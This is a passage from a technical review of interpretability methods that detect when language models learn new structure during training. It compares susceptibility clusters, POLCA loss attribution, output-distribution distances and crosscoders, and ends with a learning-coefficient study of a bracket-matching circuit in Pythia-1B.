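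That last point suggests a way to detect learning. Opening and closing quotation marks should lie together at an early checkpoint and move apart once the model treats them differently. An analyst who saw a cluster split would know roughly when the change happened and could inspect the affected tokens. But the study covers only finished models, so nobody knows yet how well this would work.

### How much the clusters show

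Some of the grouping doesn't depend on the loss landscape. As a control, the team replaced the SGLD samples with plain random noise around the trained parameters and still found 288 clusters. These were smaller, with 567 members on average instead of 976, and contained a narrower mix of tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The landscape therefore adds a good deal, but not every cluster is a structure that only susceptibilities can reveal.

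The same algorithm found between 241 and 358 clusters in five larger Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. A larger model presumably learns more patterns, so the drop from 510 is probably due to the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier in higher dimensions, and that clusters may blur together when a model responds to more patterns. The original 510 clusters still held together fairly well in the larger models, with conductances well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups.

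They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the smaller model. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a cluster's sampled tokens, and 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. In other clusters chosen at random, the matched features were almost always active on less than 5% of tokens.

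This is reasonable evidence that two quite different methods pick up some of the same patterns, but weaker evidence that they make the same distinctions. In the team's list, a single feature matches four separate clusters of the word "and", so that feature may just detect the word. Another feature matches the LaTeX command "usepackage", the first letter of "DSP16" in computer code, and the variable v after "Let". The team cautions against reading too much into the match rate.

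| Finding | What susceptibilities gave | Known beforehand? | Visible in the total loss? | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | Timing and location | Yes | Yes | Reweighting the data changed when it formed |
| Spacing fin | Rough timing and the tokens involved | Not as a structure | No separate sign of it | Removing long gaps from the data disrupted it |
| Delimiter fin | The tokens involved | The researchers predicted it | Almost no effect on the final loss | Adding runs of brackets, without the control on the original model |
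| Pythia-14M clusters | The tokens involved | Mostly familiar patterns | Not tested | None |

The spacing fin is a better example of unprompted discovery than the multigram circuit, because nobody had a hypothesis about spaces when they made the map. But the evidence about its mechanism is much weaker. Susceptibilities are good at showing which inputs a model has come to treat differently, and an analyst can read those inputs directly. Identifying the heads involved and what they compute is a separate task, which nobody has done for the fin or any of the 510 clusters.

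### Cost and rare structure

Following an unknown structure through training would require many maps. Wang and Murfet estimate that one map of the small model takes about 40 million forward passes (runs of the model on a sample of text), compared with 15 million for all of training. Mapping a hundred checkpoints would therefore take over 250 times as much computation as the training run. They expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed to train a model on the ideal amount of data grows with the square of the model's size, while the computation needed for a map grows in proportion to size if the number of components stays fixed.

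Measuring each token separately doesn't fully solve the problem of rare skills either, because the formula still contains φ_C, which is a change in the average loss. Suppose some of a head's parameters affect the loss on only one kind of token, and the sampled changes to them make that loss vary with a standard deviation of 5 nats. The covariance is about 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 if those tokens make up 1% of the data, but only 0.0025 if they make up 0.01%, and noise from the rest of the head could easily hide a value that small.

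The sample also limits which patterns the method can find. A pattern that covers one token in ten thousand would supply about 78 of the 780,000 points in the Pythia-14M study, enough for a cluster. A pattern that covers one in a hundred thousand would supply about 8, and the algorithm discards groups of fewer than 20. Sampling more text that contains the pattern would help, but then researchers would again face the problem of choosing the data.

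## Detectors that do without the learning coefficient

LLC estimates and susceptibilities can miss a structure that affects very few tokens. Other bottom-up methods don't measure the volume of the loss landscape. One divides the loss into separate histories for each token and each direction of movement through parameter space. Others compare a model's outputs at neighbouring checkpoints or track features in its activations across checkpoints.

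### How a smooth loss can hide sharp changes

Suppose a model learns ten skills, each of which matters for a tenth of the tokens. The loss on a skill's tokens falls from 1 to 0 along the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^((t − m)/100)), where t is the training step and m is the curve's midpoint. The midpoints are 300 steps apart, from step 1,000 to step 3,700. The table shows the fifth skill, whose midpoint is at step 2,200.

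| Step | Loss on the fifth skill's tokens | Average loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.998 | 0.750 |
| 1,900 | 0.953 | 0.650 |
| 2,200 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 2,500 | 0.047 | 0.450 |
| 2,800 | 0.002 | 0.350 |

The model learns most of the fifth skill between steps 1,900 and 2,500, but the average loss falls by the same 0.1 in every row. The slope of the average stays within 4% of a constant from step 1,300 to step 3,400, so a plot of it would not reveal the ten separate events.

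This works because the skills are equally important and evenly spaced. If two midpoints were far enough apart, the average would plateau between them, and a skill that mattered for half the tokens would produce a visible drop. Induction helps with many tokens, which is presumably why it leaves a bump in the loss.

The average would also fall in a straight line if the model improved steadily at all ten skills at once, so a smooth curve is not evidence of hidden breakthroughs. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In the models it studies, the validation loss barely improves over a large range of compute and then drops abruptly. Probes showed that the models had learned intermediate steps of the algorithm before the drop, and ablation showed that they needed individual features of this kind to perform the task. Structure can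 therefore form while the loss is nearly flat, although the researchers were looking for steps of a known kind of algorithm.

### Splitting the loss by token and by direction

In the example, plotting each token's loss separately would reveal all ten events. But predicting a real token may take several skills. To get the hundreds digit of a sum right, a model has to add two digits and carry from the tens column. If it learns these skills at different times, the token's loss curve combines the effects of both.

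In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore divide each token's loss a second time, by direction in parameter space. They call the method POLCA, for projection-oriented loss change allocation.

1. **Choose directions.** At each of a series of checkpoints, find the direction in which the average loss curves most, among those at right angles to all the directions already chosen. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian after removing the earlier directions. Drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run, since it probably reflects oscillation and not learning.
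2. **Attribute the changes.** Between one checkpoint and the next, credit direction b with this share of the change in a token's loss:

   (slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the model moved along b) + a correction for curvature

3. **Add them up.** The running total is the token's history along b.
4. **Cluster the histories.** For each direction, drop the tokens whose loss rises along it and group the rest by the shape of their histories. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves outliers ungrouped. A token can belong to different groups for different directions.
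5. **Date the breakthrough.** Find the step t at which a history f bends most, using [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)], and check whether it comes after the total loss has flattened.

For example, if moving one unit along b would raise a token's loss by 3 nats and the model moves 0.02 units the other way, step 2 attributes a fall of 0.06 nats to movement along b. If a token's loss is flat along b, step 2 attributes no change to the same movement, however much the loss changes for other reasons.

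### Finding the carry

For their main test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 3-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They tracked 5,000 output digits through 10,000 steps, measuring at least every 20 steps and using 50 directions. The total loss flattened at about step 1,000.

Clustering the tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digit positions but not the sums with a carry. The table compares this with several other ways of dividing the loss. Purity is the largest share of tokens with a carry in any one cluster. In LCA (loss change allocation), the older method that POLCA builds on, each direction is a single parameter.

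| What the researchers clustered | Best purity for carrying | Share of clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| LCA | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with the checkpoints shuffled when choosing directions | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

If the digits are random, a carry reaches the tens column 45% of the time and the hundreds column 49.5% of the time. A purity of 0.514 is therefore about what a cluster unrelated to carrying would have. POLCA's best cluster, found without labels, consists almost entirely of carries and contains 74% of all carries that were not outliers.

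Some of the gap between 0.514 and 0.973 comes from the number of attempts. The ordinary loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives a set for each direction, and the table reports the best. LCA is a fairer comparison because it also had 50 attempts, and POLCA still does clearly better. But random directions reach 0.902, so most of the improvement in purity does not depend on the Hessian. The Hessian matters much more for the late breakthroughs, which nearly disappear with random directions.

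Carrying was also a known skill. The researchers labelled every token for it beforehand, chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task, and used Hessian directions because they outperformed the alternatives here. Like the induction bump, the arithmetic experiment is a calibration against a known skill, but it is a harder one because the ordinary loss curves do not separate the carries.

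### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

In the last column of the table, 0.355 is the share of clusters whose largest bend comes late, but some of those bends may be gentle. Step 5 of the method dates each curve's largest bend without requiring it to be sharp. A flat, noisy curve could have its largest bend anywhere, so it would probably fall after training step 1,000, where nine tenths of this run lies. Noise can't explain the whole result, because few clusters from random directions pass the test.

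Kangaslahti and colleagues say their formula finds the start of a breakthrough, but as printed it picks the point where the loss curve bends upward most, which is where a drop in the loss ends. Unless they reversed the formula's sign in practice, a drop that began before step 1,000 and ended after it could count as hidden.

A more basic problem is that when a token's own loss falls smoothly, a sudden fall along one direction may mark only a turn in the model's path. Suppose the loss on a token is 1 − (a + b), where a and b are the model's positions along two directions. Training moves a from 0 to 0.5 over a hundred steps, and then b from 0 to 0.5 over the next hundred. The loss falls in a straight line, but the token's history along each direction falls for a hundred steps and stays flat for the other hundred. If the researcher had chosen the directions a + b and a − b instead, neither history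 would bend.

The best argument that the bends matter is that tokens with similar histories have something in common, as the carries do. Researchers could test this directly by withholding sums with carries until, say, step 3,000 and checking whether the breakthrough in the carry cluster moves. Kangaslahti and colleagues ran no such experiment. They suggest that knowing the direction would let researchers find the mechanism in the weights, but a direction combines changes to all 9 million parameters, and they did not trace any direction to a circuit.

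### Grammar in Wikipedia text

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 3-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where nobody could list the skills in advance. They analysed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and dropped four directions on which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

One cluster contains the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two other clusters separate appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) from similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The loss histories of these two groups move in opposite ways along one direction. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training, and the only skill it recovered was continuing a noun that the tokenizer had split.

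The labels come from a template. A program tagged the parts of speech of each token and the three before it, and a label counted as simple if one or two tags covered at least 70% of the cluster. The researchers then refined the wording by reading the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre. This method makes the labels reproducible but limits them to local grammar, and Kangaslahti and colleagues think the other directions probably contain skills that the template misses. They also don't report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label. There are few parts of speech and some are very common, so 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret without that figure.

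The method is hard to scale up. Its directions take a lot of compute and storage, and fifty of them for a model with a billion parameters would come to 50 billion numbers. The histories also need closely spaced checkpoints, because fewer checkpoints give the clustering less data. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope to use directions that need less compute in large models, since their alternatives lowered the purity only a little. That holds for carrying, but random directions, which need the least compute, lost nearly all the late breakthroughs that POLCA is used to find.

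### Distances between outputs

A much simpler approach ignores the parameters and asks whether the model's text has changed. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted it from methods that physicists use to find phase transitions in data. They give a model the same prompt at successive checkpoints, average the output distributions of a few checkpoints before and after a given point, and measure how different the two averages are. Their preferred score is equivalent to

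D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

where p and q are the probabilities of a given text before and after, and the sum covers all possible texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 between two checkpoints. Then D is about 0.49. If the probability instead falls by 0.05 per checkpoint over fourteen checkpoints, D between neighbours never exceeds 0.006. D is therefore large for sudden changes and close to zero for gradual ones, unless the researcher averages over more checkpoints on each side.

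The method also works when something other than training time varies. When an instruction-tuned Mistral model was asked whether a number was larger than 42, the score peaked clearly at 42, as it should. When the prompt was just a number, the score for the Pythia models (the public family that Gordon and colleagues used) had an unexpected peak between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues traced it to the tokenizer, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two. The score had detected a real change in behaviour, but the change had little to do with what the models had learned about numbers.

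To study training, they compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I", "?" and an empty string. When they averaged six checkpoints on each side of the comparison, the scores peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000. The weights in one attention layer were also changing quickly around step 80,000. When they used one checkpoint on each side, the scores for the short prompts peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000.

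These last peaks were false alarms. Arnold and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and after each one and found nearly the same outputs, so the model's behavior had changed at a single checkpoint and then returned to normal. They don't know why. The same comparison would be an easy check on any stage boundary inferred from one unusual checkpoint.

The method shows when a change happens but not which component is involved, and Arnold and colleagues did not identify a skill behind any of the training peaks or test one with an intervention. Choosing data is again a problem, because peaks occur at different times for different prompts. The researchers propose monitoring many prompts automatically, which would help, but broad prompts are likely to track very common patterns. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov,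 Levy and Bergen (2025) studied over 1,400 checkpoints and found that three simple heuristics, one of them a word's overall frequency, explain up to 98% of the variation in word-level behaviour. An unfamiliar skill would have to show up in the remaining variation.

Early peaks can also come from the training schedule. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that consecutive Pythia checkpoints differ most during the first 1,430 steps, when the learning rate is still rising. A large distance between checkpoints in this period does not indicate any particular new skill.

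### When the output lags behind the model

A model can also have the information for a task before it uses it in its answers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for each possible next token. Training changes the readout along with everything else. For a token with readout row w and an internal state h, the score is h·w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

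Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The score can therefore change because the state changed, the readout changed, or both did. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same internal state, the preferred word was "are". The state already distinguished singular from plural, but the early readout did not yet express that distinction.

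He and colleagues found that the readout reorganises most between about steps 500 and 1,600 in the three Pythia models they studied. To test whether this affects when skills appear, they trained small models, with 31 million parameters, that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the answers caught up with the internal states sooner, while the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, but theirs is one of the few studies here that intervene on training itself.

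The result limits what anyone can infer from an early change in outputs. A model's loss also depends on the readout, so POLCA histories and LLC curves could shift when the readout improves, even if no new circuit has formed upstream of it.

### Following features across checkpoints

Using the model's internal activations avoids this problem. Sparse autoencoders fitted separately to each checkpoint find different features, and matching them up is unreliable. A crosscoder solves this by using one set of features for all the checkpoints. To their knowledge, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) were the first to use one to study training, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*.

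The crosscoder takes the activations a_t(x) that each checkpoint t produces for the same token x, and computes

f(x) = σ( Σ E_t·a_t(x) + c )

â_t(x) = D_t·f(x) + d_t

Here f(x) lists how active each feature is on that token, and â_t(x) is the reconstruction of checkpoint t's activations. The function σ sets weak activations to zero. All checkpoints share f, but each has its own matrix D_t, with a direction for every feature. During fitting, a penalty on active features shrinks a feature's direction towards zero length at any checkpoint where the feature isn't useful. Plotting the length over time shows when the feature appears and disappears.

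To check this interpretation, Ge and colleagues trained probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the direction got longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

They applied the method to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features exist at random initialization and slowly decay. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000, when feature directions also become nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. Two more seeds of the smaller model and a GPT-2 model trained elsewhere showed a similar pattern.

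The turning point is also easy to see in the loss curve, where the fast initial fall ends. Before then, the models mainly learn how common each token is and which token tends to follow which, and the loss approaches the lowest value possible with that knowledge. In Pythia, the learning rate peaks soon after the turning point, and the readout is reorganising, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell what drives the change.

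The individual features are more informative. Some appear abruptly and others build up gradually, and a search for boundaries can miss the gradual ones. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token arise between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features mostly arise between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tend to peak later, though the correlation is modest (0.31 in a sample of 100) and another language model assigned the complexity scores.

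Features can keep changing after a model's benchmark accuracy levels off, so an analyst who tracked only the benchmark would see no reason to look at that period. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes this in Pythia models, where some features start by detecting a specific token and later come to represent a whole class, such as nouns formed from verbs.

### Causal tests, and features that split

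Ge and colleagues tested the features' effects on three kinds of task: making a verb agree with its subject, continuing a repeated sequence, and working out which of two people receives something. They ranked the features by their estimated effect on the answer, then removed either the top ones or all the others. In most cases a few tens of features were enough to destroy or restore performance, and random features had far less effect. The exception was the task about people, where the top features were necessary but couldn't restore performance alone.

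For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the phrase "near the desk". Different features mattered most for the task at different times, so the model kept changing how it did the task even after it could do it. A whole-model LLC curve could not show this in such detail.

These are good causal tests of what the features do at each checkpoint, but testing what made the features form would require retraining. The crosscoder found its features without labels, but the researchers chose which ones to examine by picking familiar tasks or writing rules for familiar types. Some selection was necessary because the largest dictionary has 98,304 features. The method gives an analyst a long list of candidates, each with example texts and the point in training it dates to, but no obvious way to tell which are important.

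A feature that appears late may not be new either. In Pythia-160M, three features respond to long stretches of repeated text, each appearing and disappearing suddenly in a separate period. When Ge and colleagues searched for similar directions, they found one such feature at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000. Larger dictionaries split this continuous history into more features, and an analyst could easily mistake the start of each one for a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues say such splitting is rare and occurs mainly in features that are active very often. It might explain some of the late induction features in the larger model, but they did not test that.

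A crosscoder's size grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest one for Pythia-160M covers only one layer, yet it needs two matrices of 98,304 by 768 numbers for each of 32 checkpoints. That is about 4.8 billion parameters, thirty times as many as the model has. He and colleagues avoid part of the computation by fitting a crosscoder to the readout's weights, which requires no text. They also compare the timing of changes in the readout with the timing after randomly shifting each measure in time, to estimate how often several changes would coincide by chance. The LLC stage procedure has no such baseline.

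Crosscoders have an advantage over susceptibility clusters for rare patterns. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens, in which a pattern that covers one token in ten thousand would appear about 80,000 times, compared with 78 times in the Pythia-14M study. Whether a feature forms for such a pattern still depends on the size of the dictionary, because reconstructing so few tokens well reduces the crosscoder's loss only slightly.

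### Comparing the detectors

| | POLCA | Output distances | Crosscoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | For each group of tokens | For each prompt | For each feature |
| Location | A direction across all parameters | None | A direction in one layer's activations |
| Identification | Example tokens, with grammatical labels | None for the training peaks | Example texts, and an effect on chosen tasks |
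| Known beforehand? | Carrying was, the English clusters were not | No structure identified | The types examined mostly were |
| Visible in the total loss? | Late arithmetic clusters were not | Not tested | The main turning point was |
| Intervention | None | None | Ablation of features, no retraining |

Crosscoders come closest to showing when a change happens, where it happens and what it is, though a feature in one layer is not a circuit. POLCA has the most direct claim to finding events that occur while the loss is flat. Output distances require the least access to the model, only its next-token probabilities, but they also reveal the least.

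None of these studies measured how often its detector misses a real event or reports a false one. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) checked for both errors in self-supervised training, which uses no labels. It applied three standard alarm methods to training signals from runs where the researchers knew whether and when the quality of the model's representations had started to decline. Even the best combinations, chosen after the results were known, gave an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the data) in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also gave alarms in some runs with no decline. The signals and models were different from those here, so the rates don't carry over, but the same design would work for testing these detectors.

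Kangaslahti, Arnold, Ge and their colleagues did not estimate an LLC for their checkpoints either. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the loose match between the LLC and trajectory PCA in Hoogland and colleagues' early work, which *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* also describes.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states that the loss and other simple measures already show the changes in deep linear networks, but that in more general settings the LLC detects changes other measures miss, and it cites the toy autoencoder and the small transformers. But in the autoencoder, every jump in the LLC came with a visible drop in the loss. The late stages of the regression transformer support the claim better, though there the LLC was compared with the loss and the Hessian, not with any of these newer detectors.

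A proper comparison looks feasible. The two-layer language model is smaller than both models Kangaslahti and colleagues ran POLCA on, and its LLC curve already exists. Researchers could save dense checkpoints of one run, fix each method's settings in advance, and see which method detects when the multigram circuit or the spacing fin forms. For the fin, they could also retrain with long gaps introduced at different times, to know roughly when each method should respond.

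## A test in Pythia-1B against an independently identified circuit

Most of the evidence that loss geometry responds to a known circuit comes from models with a few million parameters. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for the same link in the billion-parameter Pythia-1B. They first identified a circuit by intervening on the model, without using any geometry. Then they tested whether the geometry around each component changed when that component's role changed. This is a test of whether two kinds of measurement correspond, not a blind search for unknown structure. But a blind search in a large model would rely on that correspondence, so a poor match here would weaken the case for one.

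### The bracket-matching circuit

The task is to close brackets in the right order. After "( [ { }", the next closing bracket has to be "]", and the one after that ")". The standard solution is a stack, a list that gains an entry with each opening bracket and loses its latest entry with each closing one. The latest remaining entry determines the correct closing bracket. Since the right contents of the stack are known at every position, researchers can check whether the model stores them and whether it uses them.

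Pythia-1B has only partly learned to predict the correct closing bracket. In strings with four types of bracket, its top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket comes next. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. When only the four closing brackets are considered, its top prediction is correct 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position without moving it between positions). That makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed each one in turn. They also started from a heavily ablated model and restored components one at a time until it had recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Together with probes, attention patterns and path patching, this gave them a circuit of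 26 components:

- nine that encode the current token
- eight that update the stack
- five heads that read off the required bracket type
- one MLP that turns this type into a closing bracket
- three late MLPs that adjust the final prediction

To check the circuit, they found the directions in the activations that represent the stack and removed them from the outputs of the eight components that update it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed the same number of random directions instead. In another test, they restricted 24 components to the directions for the variables they had named, and the model kept 76% of its preference for the correct bracket. These results support the circuit well, although about a quarter of the preference depends on something else.

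These checks apply to the end of training, and the circuit was organised differently earlier. In strings with two types of bracket, one head in layer 7 contributes most at step 1,000, a second at step 3,000 and a third at the end. The comparison with geometry doesn't require a fixed circuit, because the team ablated all 144 components at each of the 154 public checkpoints. They measured each ablation's effect by how much the model's predictions changed.

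### Three ways to describe the landscape

To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues changed the parameters of one component at a time, as in weight refinement. They replaced the usual loss with the KL divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum, which removes one of the main mismatches between the theory and earlier estimates. They measured changes relative to the typical weight size in the same matrix, so a radius r of 0.1 means random changes of about a tenth of that size.

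For small r, the average loss over random directions is

average loss = A·r² + B·r⁴ + smaller terms

Here A is the Fisher trace, half the total curvature over all directions. The quartic coefficient B measures how much faster or slower the loss rises than it would from that curvature alone.

The third quantity is the LLC estimate for a purely quadratic landscape. As with a tethered SGLD chain, a direction with curvature μ contributes half of sμ/(1 + sμ), where s is here the inverse temperature times r². When s is large, the sum over all directions is roughly half the number of directions in which the component is constrained, meaning those with curvature well above 1/s. The team call this quantity the large-temperature count, although the inverse temperature is large, not the temperature.

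A component with three directions shows how the trace and the count can disagree. Here s is 1,000.

| Curvatures | Fisher trace | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0.01, 0 | 2.005 | 0.95 |
| 40, 0.01, 0 | 20.005 | 0.95 |
| 4, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.41 |

Making an already constrained direction ten times as steep raises the trace tenfold but doesn't change the count. Weakly constraining a new direction raises the count but barely changes the trace.

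To keep these measurements local, Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the altered model still makes nearly the same predictions. Among other conditions, the KL divergence must stay below 0.02 nats and accuracy can't change by more than two percentage points. Inside this region the landscape is almost exactly quadratic. At r = 0.025 the average loss typically differs from the quadratic approximation by 0.04%, and at s = 10,000 the quartic part changes the count by about 0.03%.

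This somewhat weakens an argument for the LLC, which is that in theory it can distinguish landscapes with the same Hessian. In Pythia-1B, at every scale where the team could keep the predictions intact, an LLC estimate contained very little besides curvature. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the exact LLC is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, which no experiment reaches.

The count also kept growing, about fourfold for every tenfold increase in s, because the curvatures have no gap separating constrained directions from free ones. An analyst therefore can't assign a component a single LLC value, and can only compare components or checkpoints at a chosen setting.

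### What the geometry followed

At the final checkpoint, the team estimated the LLC of each component with a sampler that, unlike SGLD, rejects some proposed steps so that the samples follow the intended distribution. The estimates ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. At the setting they used, the estimates gave nearly the same order as the Fisher trace, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

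Comparing changes is more relevant for a monitor. Ji and colleagues correlated the change in each component's trace from one checkpoint to the next with the change in its ablation effect, controlling for task loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. A second set of input strings gave similar results.

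Most of that correlation isn't specific to the component. When the team replaced each component's ablation effects with the median over the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effects of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. The trace curves of different components are very similar. They fall mostly in the first 8,000 steps and later rise again. A change in the trace therefore reveals more about the state of the whole model than about one component. An analyst could use it to tell that components in general were starting to matter more for this task, but it would be little help in deciding which ones to inspect.

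A change in a component's trace can come from other parts of the network. The team built hybrid models that took some parts from one checkpoint and the rest from the next. They attributed 44% of the change in the trace to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and only 21% to the component's own weights. The rise after step 8,000 came almost entirely from earlier layers, which were changing the component's input.

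The gain Fisher, which measures how sharply the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, did follow individual components closely. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, and of 0.12 with the model-wide median. However, ablation scales that same output down to zero, so the comparison is between a slight ablation and a complete one. The gain Fisher is useful, takes little compute, and doesn't require choosing what to replace the output with, but it isn't independent evidence that the shape of the parameter landscape reveals a component's role. Once the team controlled for the gain Fisher, the trace had almost no association left with ablation (0.07 for changes).

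The count is more specific to the component than the trace is, with a correlation of 0.40 for the component's own effects and 0.13 for the model-wide median. But the correlation was 0.47 among the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 among the 26 in it. This is the most awkward result, because the count is the measurement closest to what the LLC is meant to capture, and the circuit components are the ones an analyst would most want to follow. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows more important by relying more heavily on directions that are already constrained, like the first change in the toy example.

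The 0.09 is limited evidence because only 13 of the 154 checkpoints come from the first 2,000 steps, when much of the learning happened. The checkpoints are at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000. In strings with two types of bracket, a probe for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket explained 3% of the variation at the start, 56% by step 2,000 and 68% at the end. The correlations therefore mostly describe how a circuit is strengthened and reorganised after its main variables are in place. A count could still rise when a circuit first forms, as new directions become constrained, and a study with closely spaced early checkpoints could test that.

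### Redundant heads

The eight heads in the first layer have partly overlapping functions, so they are hard to study with any method that examines components separately. At step 32,000, removing all eight together lowers the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, out of about 3.55. The effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 0.08.

Ji and colleagues give a small example of how geometry can miss this. Suppose two components set the values a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is a + b − ab. If b stays at 1, the output is a + 1 − a = 1 whatever a is, and the same holds for b if a stays at 1. Each component on its own seems free to vary, with no curvature, but setting both to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

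The real heads behaved much like this. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but almost not at all with the effect of removing them all together (0.03). The team also estimated an LLC for the eight heads together. At the end of training it was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, which fits the theory for components that constrain some of the same directions. But this joint estimate didn't track the effect of removing all the heads either. It rose from 1.80 at step 32,000 to 3.90 at the end, while the effect fell from 2.80 to 1.56.

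This is also an example of a change that performance doesn't show. Between those two steps, the heads went from being almost completely interchangeable to mattering individually, but the model's preference for the correct bracket ended almost exactly where it had been. The researchers were able to find the shift with joint ablation because they had already singled out this group of heads.

The team measured interaction curvature, which is how much changing one component alters the model's response to another. On three new sets of strings, it had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both components, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The signal seems real because it was stable across the sets, but it is too weak to identify an unknown pair of cooperating components.

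### Ordinary text and the choice of units

When Ji and colleagues repeated the final-checkpoint comparison on brackets in natural text, the rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and it was slightly negative among attention heads. Some loss of agreement was likely, because they had identified the circuit only on artificial strings and the natural sample had 177 scored positions, against 5,493 for the artificial strings. The circuit still plays some role in natural text, where removing the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

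Part of the drop depends on how the team scaled the random changes. Their main analysis moved each weight in proportion to the typical weight in its matrix. When they moved all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Neither choice is obviously right, and someone searching for an unknown circuit would have no ablation results to help them choose. The spread of results is about as large as the effect of switching from artificial to natural text, so it is hard to generalise from any single correlation. The study also covers only one model and one task.

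### How far the standard sampler travels

An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the landscape close to a checkpoint. Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD chains move in Pythia-1B, using five components and the full model at each of four checkpoints. With settings from the estimator's reference software, a typical weight moved by about three times its usual size at the smaller of two step sizes and seven times at the larger. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended in the region where the model's predictions are preserved.

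Each SGLD step adds random noise with variance η, so after 160 steps with η = 0.00001 the noise has moved a weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04. This is three times the size of a weight of 0.013, though it would hardly matter for weights around 1. The tether is too weak to prevent this drift, because even with γ = 100 it lets a weight spread by up to 1/√γ = 0.1 where the loss doesn't constrain it.

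At the smaller step size, the chains also drifted towards parameters that did better than the checkpoint on the small batch of bracket strings. Nearly all the resulting estimates were negative, and so clearly wrong. At the larger step size, the chains for the full model and the MLPs diverged.

A stronger tether doesn't fix the method. Holding each weight within 5% of its usual size requires a γ of about 700,000. With a tether this strong, the loss barely influences where the chain goes, and the samples are just random noise around the checkpoint. Averaging the loss over such noise mostly measures the Fisher trace, which a researcher can compute directly.

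Before this check, the team had run SGLD on every component and on the full model at all 154 checkpoints, with a much weaker tether. In the full model at the end of training, sampling raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 nats to an average of 10.6, close to the 10.8 nats of guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. If the samples are about equally bad at every checkpoint, their average loss hardly changes, and subtracting the checkpoint's own loss from it gives the loss curve upside down. The full-model estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss on this task. The resemblance was much weaker after step 2,000, but a boundary early in such a curve would add no information beyond the loss curve.

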